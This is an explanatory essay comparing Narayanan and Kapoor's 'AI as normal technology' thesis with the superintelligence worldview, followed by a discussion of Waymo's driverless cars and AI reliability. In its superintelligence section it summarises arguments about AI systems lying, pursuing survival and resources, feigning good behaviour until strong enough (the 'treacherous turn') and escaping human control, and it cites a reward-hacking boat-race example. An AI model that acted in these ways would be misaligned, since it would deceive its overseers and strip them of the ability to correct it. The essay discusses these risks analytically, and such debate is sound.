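# The AI-as-normal-technology thesis and how it differs from the superintelligence worldview

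## The 2025 essay and the view it opposes

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about how artificial intelligence will change society and what governments should do about it. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that such technologies change a great deal, but over decades and in ways that depend on what people and institutions do with them. They oppose the view, common in the best-known writing on the future of AI, that an agent far more capable than humanity will arrive and that its goals will then determine what happens to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the worldview of AI as impending superintelligence.

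The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published the essay in mid-April 2025 (the citation is dated the 14th) to accompany a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at the same centre, according to the biographies on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

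Narayanan and Kapoor already had an audience from their book *AI Snake Oil* (September 2024), which attacked AI products that do not do what their sellers claim. They mainly criticized software that predicts what a person will do, such as breach bail, and were much less critical of chatbots and image generators. In a review, *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, Collins (2026) praised the book's critique of business practice but found its case against existential risk (the risk that AI could end humanity) less convincing, though he added that they had developed that case a lot since. Their 2025 essay turned from today's products to the coming decades. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for educators, treats "normal" as a very different kind of rhetoric from "snake oil".

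The response to the essay surprised Narayanan and Kapoor. On 9 September 2025 they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done; the New York Times had run three opinion pieces on it in a month. They renamed their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, after the essay and announced a book they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. *At a glance*, an index of their writing that runs to August 2026, describes the essay as the one "we are expanding into our next book". By then they had also applied its framework to software engineering, legal services and scientific research. Ezra Klein called the essay "extremely influential" when he interviewed Narayanan in October 2026 for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

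### Some terms

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads into most parts of an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor give electricity, computers and the internet as examples. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose 1995 paper gave the term its usual meaning, described a technology that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts its users to invent things of their own.

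Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines it as a single system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it less strictly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that under any definition of this kind, the list of valuable tasks keeps changing, because once a machine does a task cheaply, the task becomes less valuable and people move on to work that machines do not yet do. In their guide they add that nobody may be able to tell, even after the fact, whether a developer has built AGI.

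Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developer or user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor use "misalignment" narrowly, for a system that acts against that intent although nobody means any harm. For example, a program trained to win a boat race might learn to circle forever and collect points because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. A criminal using a chatbot to write phishing emails would be misuse. Writers on superintelligence often use "alignment" more broadly, to mean getting a system much more capable than people to want what is good for people.

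### The superintelligence worldview

The superintelligence worldview, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, includes people who disagree with one another about many things. The idea goes back at least to the 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its fullest academic treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published the starkest version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. Two weeks before the normal-technology essay appeared, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. His group, the AI Futures Project,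 later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Some people inside AI companies also hold the view, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2023 post on governing superintelligence by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI.

The superintelligence worldview starts from the claim that general intelligence is a real property, an ability to learn, plan and solve problems across many fields, and that some creatures have much more of it than others. Bostrom opens his book by observing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, which he attributes to a modest human advantage in general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into two skills, predicting the world and steering it towards an outcome. The AI Futures Project concedes that intelligence is hard to compare when the gap is small, but argues that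 large gaps are clear enough to reason with.

Holders of the view also think that machines could become far more intelligent than humans. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Bostrom defined "superintelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he gave physical reasons to think machines could surpass us. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of his day ran at about two billion cycles a second. Engineers can also enlarge a computer or copy its software, but they can't do either with a brain.

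Good also supplied the step that makes the change sudden. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at every such activity can design a better machine, which can design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom wrote the process as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the design effort going into it (Bostrom calls this optimisation power), and R is the difficulty of each further gain (he calls this recalcitrance). While human engineers supply the effort, O does not depend on I, and if R stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. Once the system does most of its own design work, O grows in proportion to I, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval. But if R rises as fast as I, growth becomes linear again. The premise therefore rests on the empirical assumption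 that gains will not get harder faster than the machine gets better at finding them. The AI Futures Project makes this assumption and expects such a loop to begin within 2 to 10 years.

None of this makes the machine's goals good. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He adds that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running and acquires more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't write goals into current models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and the resulting drives need not match what the trainers intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it carries energy, and people then invented sweeteners that carry none. In an interview that Prospect quotes, Kokotajlo said that researchers were catching AI systems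 in what looked like deliberate lies, which neither their instructions nor the intended effect of their training called for. That is decent evidence that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour, but weaker evidence that a system has lasting aims of its own, which the argument also needs.

The last premise is that people cannot keep control of an agent much more capable than they are. Bostrom thought that restricting a system's access to the world could work only for a while, because a system with bad goals and enough understanding of its position would behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer needed to. He called this the treacherous turn. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his blog post *AI #197* that people could lose control even without such a turn, because once a superintelligence exists, very strong forces will push them to hand power over to it, even if its goals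 are good. He also sees no reason to think that anyone could make its goals good.

The speed of AI progress matters less to this argument than its prominence suggests. Even if AI improved slowly, people could not control a system with the wrong goals once it had far surpassed them, though they would have more time to notice and correct those goals. People who accept the premises do not all expect disaster. Programmable Mutter's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, which discusses Adam Becker's critical book *More Everything Forever*, describes Yudkowsky as expecting extinction if AI goes wrong and immortality and near-limitless wealth if it goes right. Narayanan and Kapoor say they oppose both utopian and dystopian visions because, in their reading, the two share a picture of what AI is.

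### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

Their main claims in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay are these:

- The benefits and risks of AI arise mostly when people deploy it, and much less when developers build it.
- Progress happens in separate stages, from new methods to products to adoption to wider social change, and each stage has its own speed limits.
- "Superintelligence" is a poor concept for thinking about AI's effects, because what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment.
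- The right comparison for an AI system is a person or team working with the help of AI.
- AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and doing so takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.
- Misalignment, deception by AI systems included, is an engineering problem, and the main defences against it lie outside the model.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the stages with one example. Large language models are the new capability, an AI code editor is a product, people making simple apps for themselves are the early adopters, and extreme personalisation is the adaptation that follows.

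"AI as Normal Technology" presents all this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. It does not claim that AI is about to stop improving, though many readers missed this. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected a leap. A few weeks later, in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor called the reaction strange. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model release nor a breakthrough should change readers' view of the thesis. Testing it therefore requires evidence other than benchmark scores.

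They also leave military AI out of the essay, writing that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. The AI Futures Project says the three groups whose use of AI matters most in its scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military, so the two sides are not yet arguing about military use.

The two views call for some conflicting policies. If superintelligence is coming, it makes sense to keep powerful AI in few hands through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), because governments can watch a few developers more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would do harm if AI is normal technology, because fewer firms would control the market and a flaw in one widely used model would expose every product that depended on it. They prefer competition, open models and several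 regulators, though they admit that these could let a dangerous system loose if they are wrong. Other measures help in either case, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on how people misuse AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the riskier measures "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course.

### Why the two sides talk past each other

At the end of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods for finding things out, predictions and possibly values, all of which reinforce one another. Vocabulary can carry hidden assumptions. For example, asking when superintelligence will arrive assumes that the word refers to something.

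The two sides also have different standards of evidence. The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario, which the team considers a defect in their framework. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of forecasting makes sense only within the rival worldview. They think there is no single path to describe because people and institutions could still bring about radically different futures.

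The two views differ most clearly on self-improvement, which the AI Futures Project calls the key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor give it little more than a paragraph in the essay. In the guide, they argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside those systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. The AI Futures Project answers that AI companies face few such obstacles when they use their own tools, and that a company with a superintelligence could use it to remove others, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede more than the main text suggests, acknowledging that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds.

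Because the claims within each view are bundled together, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a position halfway between the two risks being inconsistent, and that if their own view is wrong, it will probably be wrong as a whole. This seems overstated, because they say in their own guide that their economic and safety cases rest on largely different arguments, and that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. For example, someone could believe that AI will spread slowly through hospitals and law firms and still worry about what a company's most capable system does before it reaches customers.

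The best way to separate the claims bundled into each worldview is to look at concrete cases, such as a factory switching from steam to electricity, a driverless car, a chess engine, or a machine told to make paperclips. People on both sides will agree about a lot in each case, so the task is to find the premise where they start to disagree.

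## Electricity and the meaning of "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity in the second sentence of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The economic historian Paul David showed that factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and the work people did in them. Near the end of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume that AI, despite its obvious differences, is similar enough to earlier technologies that the usual patterns will hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

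The comparison is therefore a default that evidence could overturn, and it concerns only how a technology and a society affect each other. It also extends only so far into the future. Narayanan and Kapoor write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today and decline to say what comes after that.

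A believer in the superintelligence worldview can accept this history and still reject the comparison, because a generator has no goals and cannot design a better generator. Thompson (2026) describes this worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noting that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The two sides disagree about whether this difference already counts as the specific evidence needed to overturn the default.

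### Description, prediction, prescription

Different evidence bears on the thesis as a description, as a prediction and as a prescription.

As a description, the thesis holds that current AI systems are tools that people control, and that their effects depend on who uses them and for what. This would be wrong if hospitals, courts and banks were handing important decisions to AI about as fast as developers could build the systems, or if operators could not stop or correct systems in ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor call the rate of adoption a key metric, and wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Headline adoption figures can mislead. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a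 chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

Thompson, a journalist who writes about economics and technology, thought in May 2026 that much of the evidence fitted the description. American growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed easy to automate. But these figures do little to distinguish between the two views, because someone who expects a sudden change also expects ordinary figures until it starts.

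Narayanan and Kapoor predict what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them, mainly because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Confirming the prediction will take decades, but it would be proved wrong sooner if machines took over a large part of the economy within a few years. It would also be in doubt if companies that removed human oversight kept beating their more careful competitors.

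Narayanan and Kapoor recommend treating AI as societies have treated other powerful technologies, by regulating its uses and building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. This would be bad advice if harm arrived faster than ordinary institutions could respond. To allow for error, they prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions failed.

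The prediction and the prescription are hard to test separately because people stay in control in the predicted future partly by following the advice. Suppose a company gave an AI system wide access to its operations and then lost control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the company had ignored their advice, while a critic could say that companies were always going to ignore it. The thesis is still testable because it makes a claim about business incentives. Researchers can check whether most firms find control worth paying for, and if they do, the critic is wrong.

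### What "normal" does not mean

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". They included "normal" to signal an alternative to the idea that AI is an exception to everything known about technology. They left out "a" because "AI as *a* normal technology" would suggest that they had sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones and called AI normal, or that they meant one kind of AI, such as large language models. They mean all the technologies that people call AI.

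AI could be disruptive and harmful and still be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. They think their expectations about AI's effect on work are at the more aggressive end of economists' views. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which crowded people into cities and harsh workplaces and helped give rise to socialism. Thompson lists other normal effects of new technology, including financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to restrain, lost jobs, and years of dangerous practice before regulators catch up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining.

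"Normal" does not mean predictable either. AI companions, and the delusions that some users develop when a chatbot keeps agreeing with them, surprised most observers. Many people had also expected AI to be manipulating elections by September 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this had not happened. They also point to a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried to describe the world of 2026. They found his forecasts about the technology eerily accurate but his forecasts about its social effects mostly wrong in direction, which he conceded. He is only one forecaster, but the contrast fits their view that a technology's design reveals little about how people will use it.

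Calling AI "normal" does not mean that it will stop improving, so Narayanan and Kapoor seek to control AI by limiting the power that people give to capable systems.

These claims rest on their rejection of technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. In particular, they reject the notion that AI will be an agent in determining its own future. They give historical examples of law changing a technology's course. The ESIGN Act of 2000 gave electronic signatures legal force in the United States, which helped people trust online transactions. Small drones spread quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016.

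Narayanan and Kapoor draw a sharper contrast from nuclear technology. Weapons and power stations both use nuclear fission, but governments raced to build weapons and did not race in the same way to build power stations. An accident at a power station mostly hurts the country that runs it, and in many countries the public turned against the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments have no obvious reason to race one another into careless civilian use of AI. This conclusion holds only if accidents stay local, and people who hold the superintelligence worldview fear one that would not.

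The legal scholar Paul Ohm defends the word "normal" in a June 2026 review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors write about scholarship they like. He expects readers to misinterpret the word, and thinks the misinterpretation will be constructive. He also thinks the word brings together people with very different complaints about AI and puts the burden of proof on those who say the coming decades will be unlike anything before. But he criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for relying too heavily on resilience, and would rather they said more about the small number of investors who will profit from AI and the political power that comes with the money.

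Knowing who has the burden of proof doesn't settle what a government should do while the question is still open, and many people who fear extinction think that even a small chance of it justifies precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody has a sound basis for putting a number on that chance, because there is no record of similar events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

### How weak is the claim?

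In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain, including deployment, lies between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society, and that this gives people many chances to intervene. They call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological.

If it were really a tautology, it would be compatible with any future at all. In fact it rules out quite a lot:

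- A breakthrough in a laboratory cannot transform the economy by itself, however large it is.
- A model cannot cause a catastrophe before anyone deploys it.
- An AI system that improves its own design does not gain power over the world just by doing so.
- The speed of progress in capabilities is not the main thing for governments to worry about.
- An AI system's goals will not settle the outcome, because people can intervene along the way.

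The *AI 2027* team would dispute most of this list, as would Yudkowsky and Soares. The claim seems modest only to someone who already shares its assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less grant this when they say that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

The claim that risks arise from deployment also depends heavily on what "deploy" means. In a broad sense, a company deploys a model as soon as its own staff use it, for example to write code for the next model. The claim is then almost certainly true, since a model that nobody runs can't hurt anyone, but it offers little comfort, because a company can deploy a model this way without involving any customer or regulator. In a narrower sense, deployment means releasing a system to people outside the company, where customers, courts and regulators can push back. The claim is then reassuring but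 open to dispute, and any harm a model does while its developer is still training or testing it counts against the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor need the broad sense for their claim to be nearly tautological, but the narrow sense for it to be a reason not to worry much about the speed of development.

### Would AI that does most human work be normal?

A common complaint is that the word "normal" doesn't fit the future described by Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that machines might one day do every task that people do now. When the Industrial Revolution replaced muscle power, people moved into work that needed their minds. If machines then do the mental work as well, there may be no similar kind of work left for people to move into. A world in which executives take their strategy from a machine would strike most people as science fiction, even if economists called it normal.

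Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the essay that work has already changed almost beyond recognition once. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual, while many people in today's factories monitor machines, program them and deal with their breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to specify and oversee what AI does in a similar way. The objection is a fair criticism of the word "normal", and the guide partly accepts it by expressing regret about the title. The objection damages the thesis only if machines can take over the overseeing too. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that companies will be tempted to let AI run whole processes, but that the resulting safety risks will hold them back. Past changes in work don't guarantee that companies will behave this way.

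### A rival comparison: AI as a social technology

Other scholars agree that AI is not becoming an agent, but compare it with technologies other than electricity. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in Science a month before the essay, describes a large model as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. It also describes such a model as combining features of older technologies such as pictures and writing. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and his co-author Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, developed the idea in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*.

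Farrell and Shalizi argue that a language model creates a social relation between its user and the people who wrote the texts it learned from. The user seems to be dealing only with a machine, but someone with enough access could trace an answer back to particular texts and the people who wrote them. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution", and joke that the Singularity, the moment when runaway machine intelligence is supposed to remake the world, began two centuries ago. They say stories about all-powerful AI are "not nearly weird enough" to match the usually messy results of new technology.

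Farrell and Shalizi's view differs from the normal-technology view in emphasis. Electricity carries no content, but a language model's output draws on other people's work, so what society owes writers and publishers becomes a central question. Narayanan and Kapoor also take up that question and suggest that publishers should be able to bargain with AI companies under a regulator's supervision, but they treat this as one policy among many. They also make predictions, while Farrell and Shalizi think AI's consequences are impossible to predict and that scholars can only study them as they happen.

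The social-technology comparison works best for models that learned from human writing. It fits less well with programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, given little more than the rules. A defender of the superintelligence worldview would say that the source of a model's knowledge does not limit what it can do once someone gives it tools and a goal.

### Thompson and extraordinary regulation

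Thompson calls the normal-technology essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI he has seen. He accepts its account of slow economic change but disagrees with it about risk. As Narayanan and Kapoor report his argument, every general-purpose technology brings new dangers that are hard to foresee from past patterns, and AI is worse because its models develop dangerous abilities, in hacking and biology for example, that even their developers did not know about. Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal and that governments must therefore make "extraordinary regulations", including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

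Narayanan and Kapoor replied on 21 May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that someone anticipates and nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products a criminal might misuse.
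- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor put voluntary testing of models before release low on the scale, and call export controls on chips modest. They worry most about a system in which the government licenses each new model and restricts open-weight ones. Thompson had not proposed this in detail. They say he was vague about what he wanted, and that they worked out themselves what enforcement would require.

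Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of an abnormal technology is nuclear weapons. Stopping their spread has taken an international treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The rules were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to do without. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are well known, and they estimate that hostile states can match the most advanced models within months. Advanced chips are also a physical input, and governments already control them, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that open-weight models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can only cause a delay of that length. They still think the delay is useful if defenders take advantage of it, which leaves room for some of the limits that Thompson might want.

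Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, and their best evidence comes from computer security. For years, engineers have used programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unexpected inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so fuzzers became a core part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were much rougher, with teenagers knocking major websites offline, and that government action could plausibly have reduced the damage. Schools, hospitals and power grids could now be in a similar position.

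The reply does not fully answer Thompson's argument. Resilience is easiest to build against dangers that people can identify in advance. For example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders because they know what a dangerous order might look like. Thompson is concerned about abilities that nobody foresaw, and general preparedness helps less against those.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI before causing harm, which limits the comparison with electricity. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electric power, but a criminal with a capable model may only need a target. Misuse therefore requires far fewer steps than the adoption process that makes them calm about jobs. Their case on safety depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on whether governments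 fund the defenders in time. They call the US federal government's record on this underwhelming. They warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience will end up having to take extraordinary measures anyway, at greater cost and with less effect.

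## Self-driving cars and the separate stages of AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow economic change because they think a new method changes little until developers have turned it into products and organisations have learned to use them. They divide the process into four stages and name something that slows each one:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that raise what AI can do. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is expensive.
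- Innovation is the building of products and applications from those methods. Developers learn from real use, and they can't learn quickly where mistakes are costly or where the knowledge they need exists only in employees' heads.
- Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Even when a product is free and online, people need time to change their habits and to find out where it goes wrong.
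- Diffusion is the social process by which adoption spreads. Firms may have to reorganise, and laws and norms may have to change.

"AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two reasons invention can be slow. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and Johan Chu and James Evans found in an analysis of more than a billion citations that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But the essay's argument does not require invention to be slow. It depends on limits in the later stages, where its main example is the driverless car.

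### Chess in hours, driving in decades

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself in a simple loop. It adjusted its play according to who won each game, then faced a slightly better opponent. The games took place inside computers, the rules were exact and losing did no harm, so engineers could run as many games as their machines allowed. The program needed only hours to learn to play better than any human.

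Driverless cars improve through a feedback loop. Better software lets a company's cars drive in more realistic conditions, where they collect better data that engineers use to improve the software. Narayanan and Kapoor say this process took over two decades because of safety. A mistake on a public road can kill someone, so a company can make each round of driving only somewhat larger than the last.

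The history of Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows these rounds growing. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, recounts that Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened to the public without drivers in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024. Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, so roughly four fifths of its driverless miles came in the last eighteen months of that period. Progress was slow mostly in the early rounds, when the fleet was small and nobody knew how safe it was.

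### Waymo in late 2026

By September 2026, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week (Infobae, 2026, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*), compared with about 400,000 in February. By the end of October it was operating in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for software corrections (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

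Waymo has grown fast from a very small base. It has reported driving just over four million miles a week, which is about 0.007% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year when annualized.

The growth has also been uneven. SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo planned to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that it also wanted 8,000 cars by then, which looks out of reach given the size of the November recall. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in the state regulator's data that September was a record month in California, with about 357,000 rides a week. But rides for the quarter fell 3% while the cars drove 18% more miles, and 47.9% of those miles carried no passenger. Waymo's remote staff helped a car about 4.9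 times per thousand miles, a small example of the oversight work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to become common. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

Officials in several of the largest American cities are reluctant to let Waymo operate, citing traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs. This is a limit on diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and safer driving software would not remove it.

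Waymo's safety record is good. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo produced the comparison itself, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways. Critics add that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may largely reflect automatic emergency braking, which any new car could have. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that such summary figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures.

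In an outside check, IIHS researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial contacts, and kept the crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The sample was only 64 crashes, and the cars did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where they had driven least. IIHS could not do the same for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. The study, *Rise of the machines*, calls its method of coding crash narratives unsustainable as fleets grow. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets is fairly strong, but it covers one company.

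### Capability and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between being able to do a task and doing it correctly nearly every time. Waymo's trouble on freeways is a good example. The company says its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so they have the capability. But if they handled 99.99% of those zones correctly, they would still get about one wrong a day.

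In April 2026 a Waymo safety committee began reviewing six events from that month in which cars had failed to recognise road closures, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported. In June it recalled 3,871 cars. Its filing with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes cars that could enter a construction zone at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or did not recognise the zone. The cars began returning to freeways at the end of July. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways after more incidents in construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway driving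 across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events.

The same gap has held back AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Booking travel and answering customers are much less dangerous than driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor think mistakes there are still serious enough that developers can't let agents learn by trial and error on real customers.

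### When laboratory tests mislead

A developer can also wrongly believe that a system is reliable. Epic, an American company that makes software for managing hospital patient records, sold a tool that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

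One cause was a variable that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so in old patient records the prescription strongly predicted that the patient had it. But a warning is useful only before a doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription yet. Testing the tool on more old records could not expose the problem, because those records also included the prescriptions.

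Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this help explain why institutions have been so slow to use complex models for important decisions about people. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of predictive software, such as estimating criminal risk, and most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Simple models are easier to check, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require evidence before allowing a medical device onto the market.

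One badly designed tool is weak evidence for this argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditors to get much better at catching such errors. But other systems have also failed in ways that their developers did not foresee. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because the developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Waymo said that by November 2025 it had finished a software fix to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations came after the fix, and a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

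### The ladder of generality and the bar exam

Many people expect application work to disappear as AI becomes more general. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do a new task. Programmable computers removed the need to build a new machine for each task. With machine learning, programmers could collect examples instead of writing out the logic. With a large language model, a user can often just describe the task, and building a translation program has become almost trivial. On this view, the top rung is an AGI that does everything straight away and needs no applications.

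Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can see how many steps remain on the way to general AI. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards that goal in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that general methods leave much product-specific work undone. AI researchers often cite the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about methods but say it has never been close to true of products. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, but engineers still write roughly a million lines of other code around them. This example has probably weakened since 2025, because AI tools can now write much of that code. Firms' unwritten knowledge is harder to automate, because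 developers have to learn it separately in each sector and sometimes in each organisation.

They make the same distinction when they discuss benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam for lawyers. The exam gives a lot of weight to legal knowledge, which language models are good at recalling and applying, and little to skills that a computerised test can't easily measure. This is a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure.

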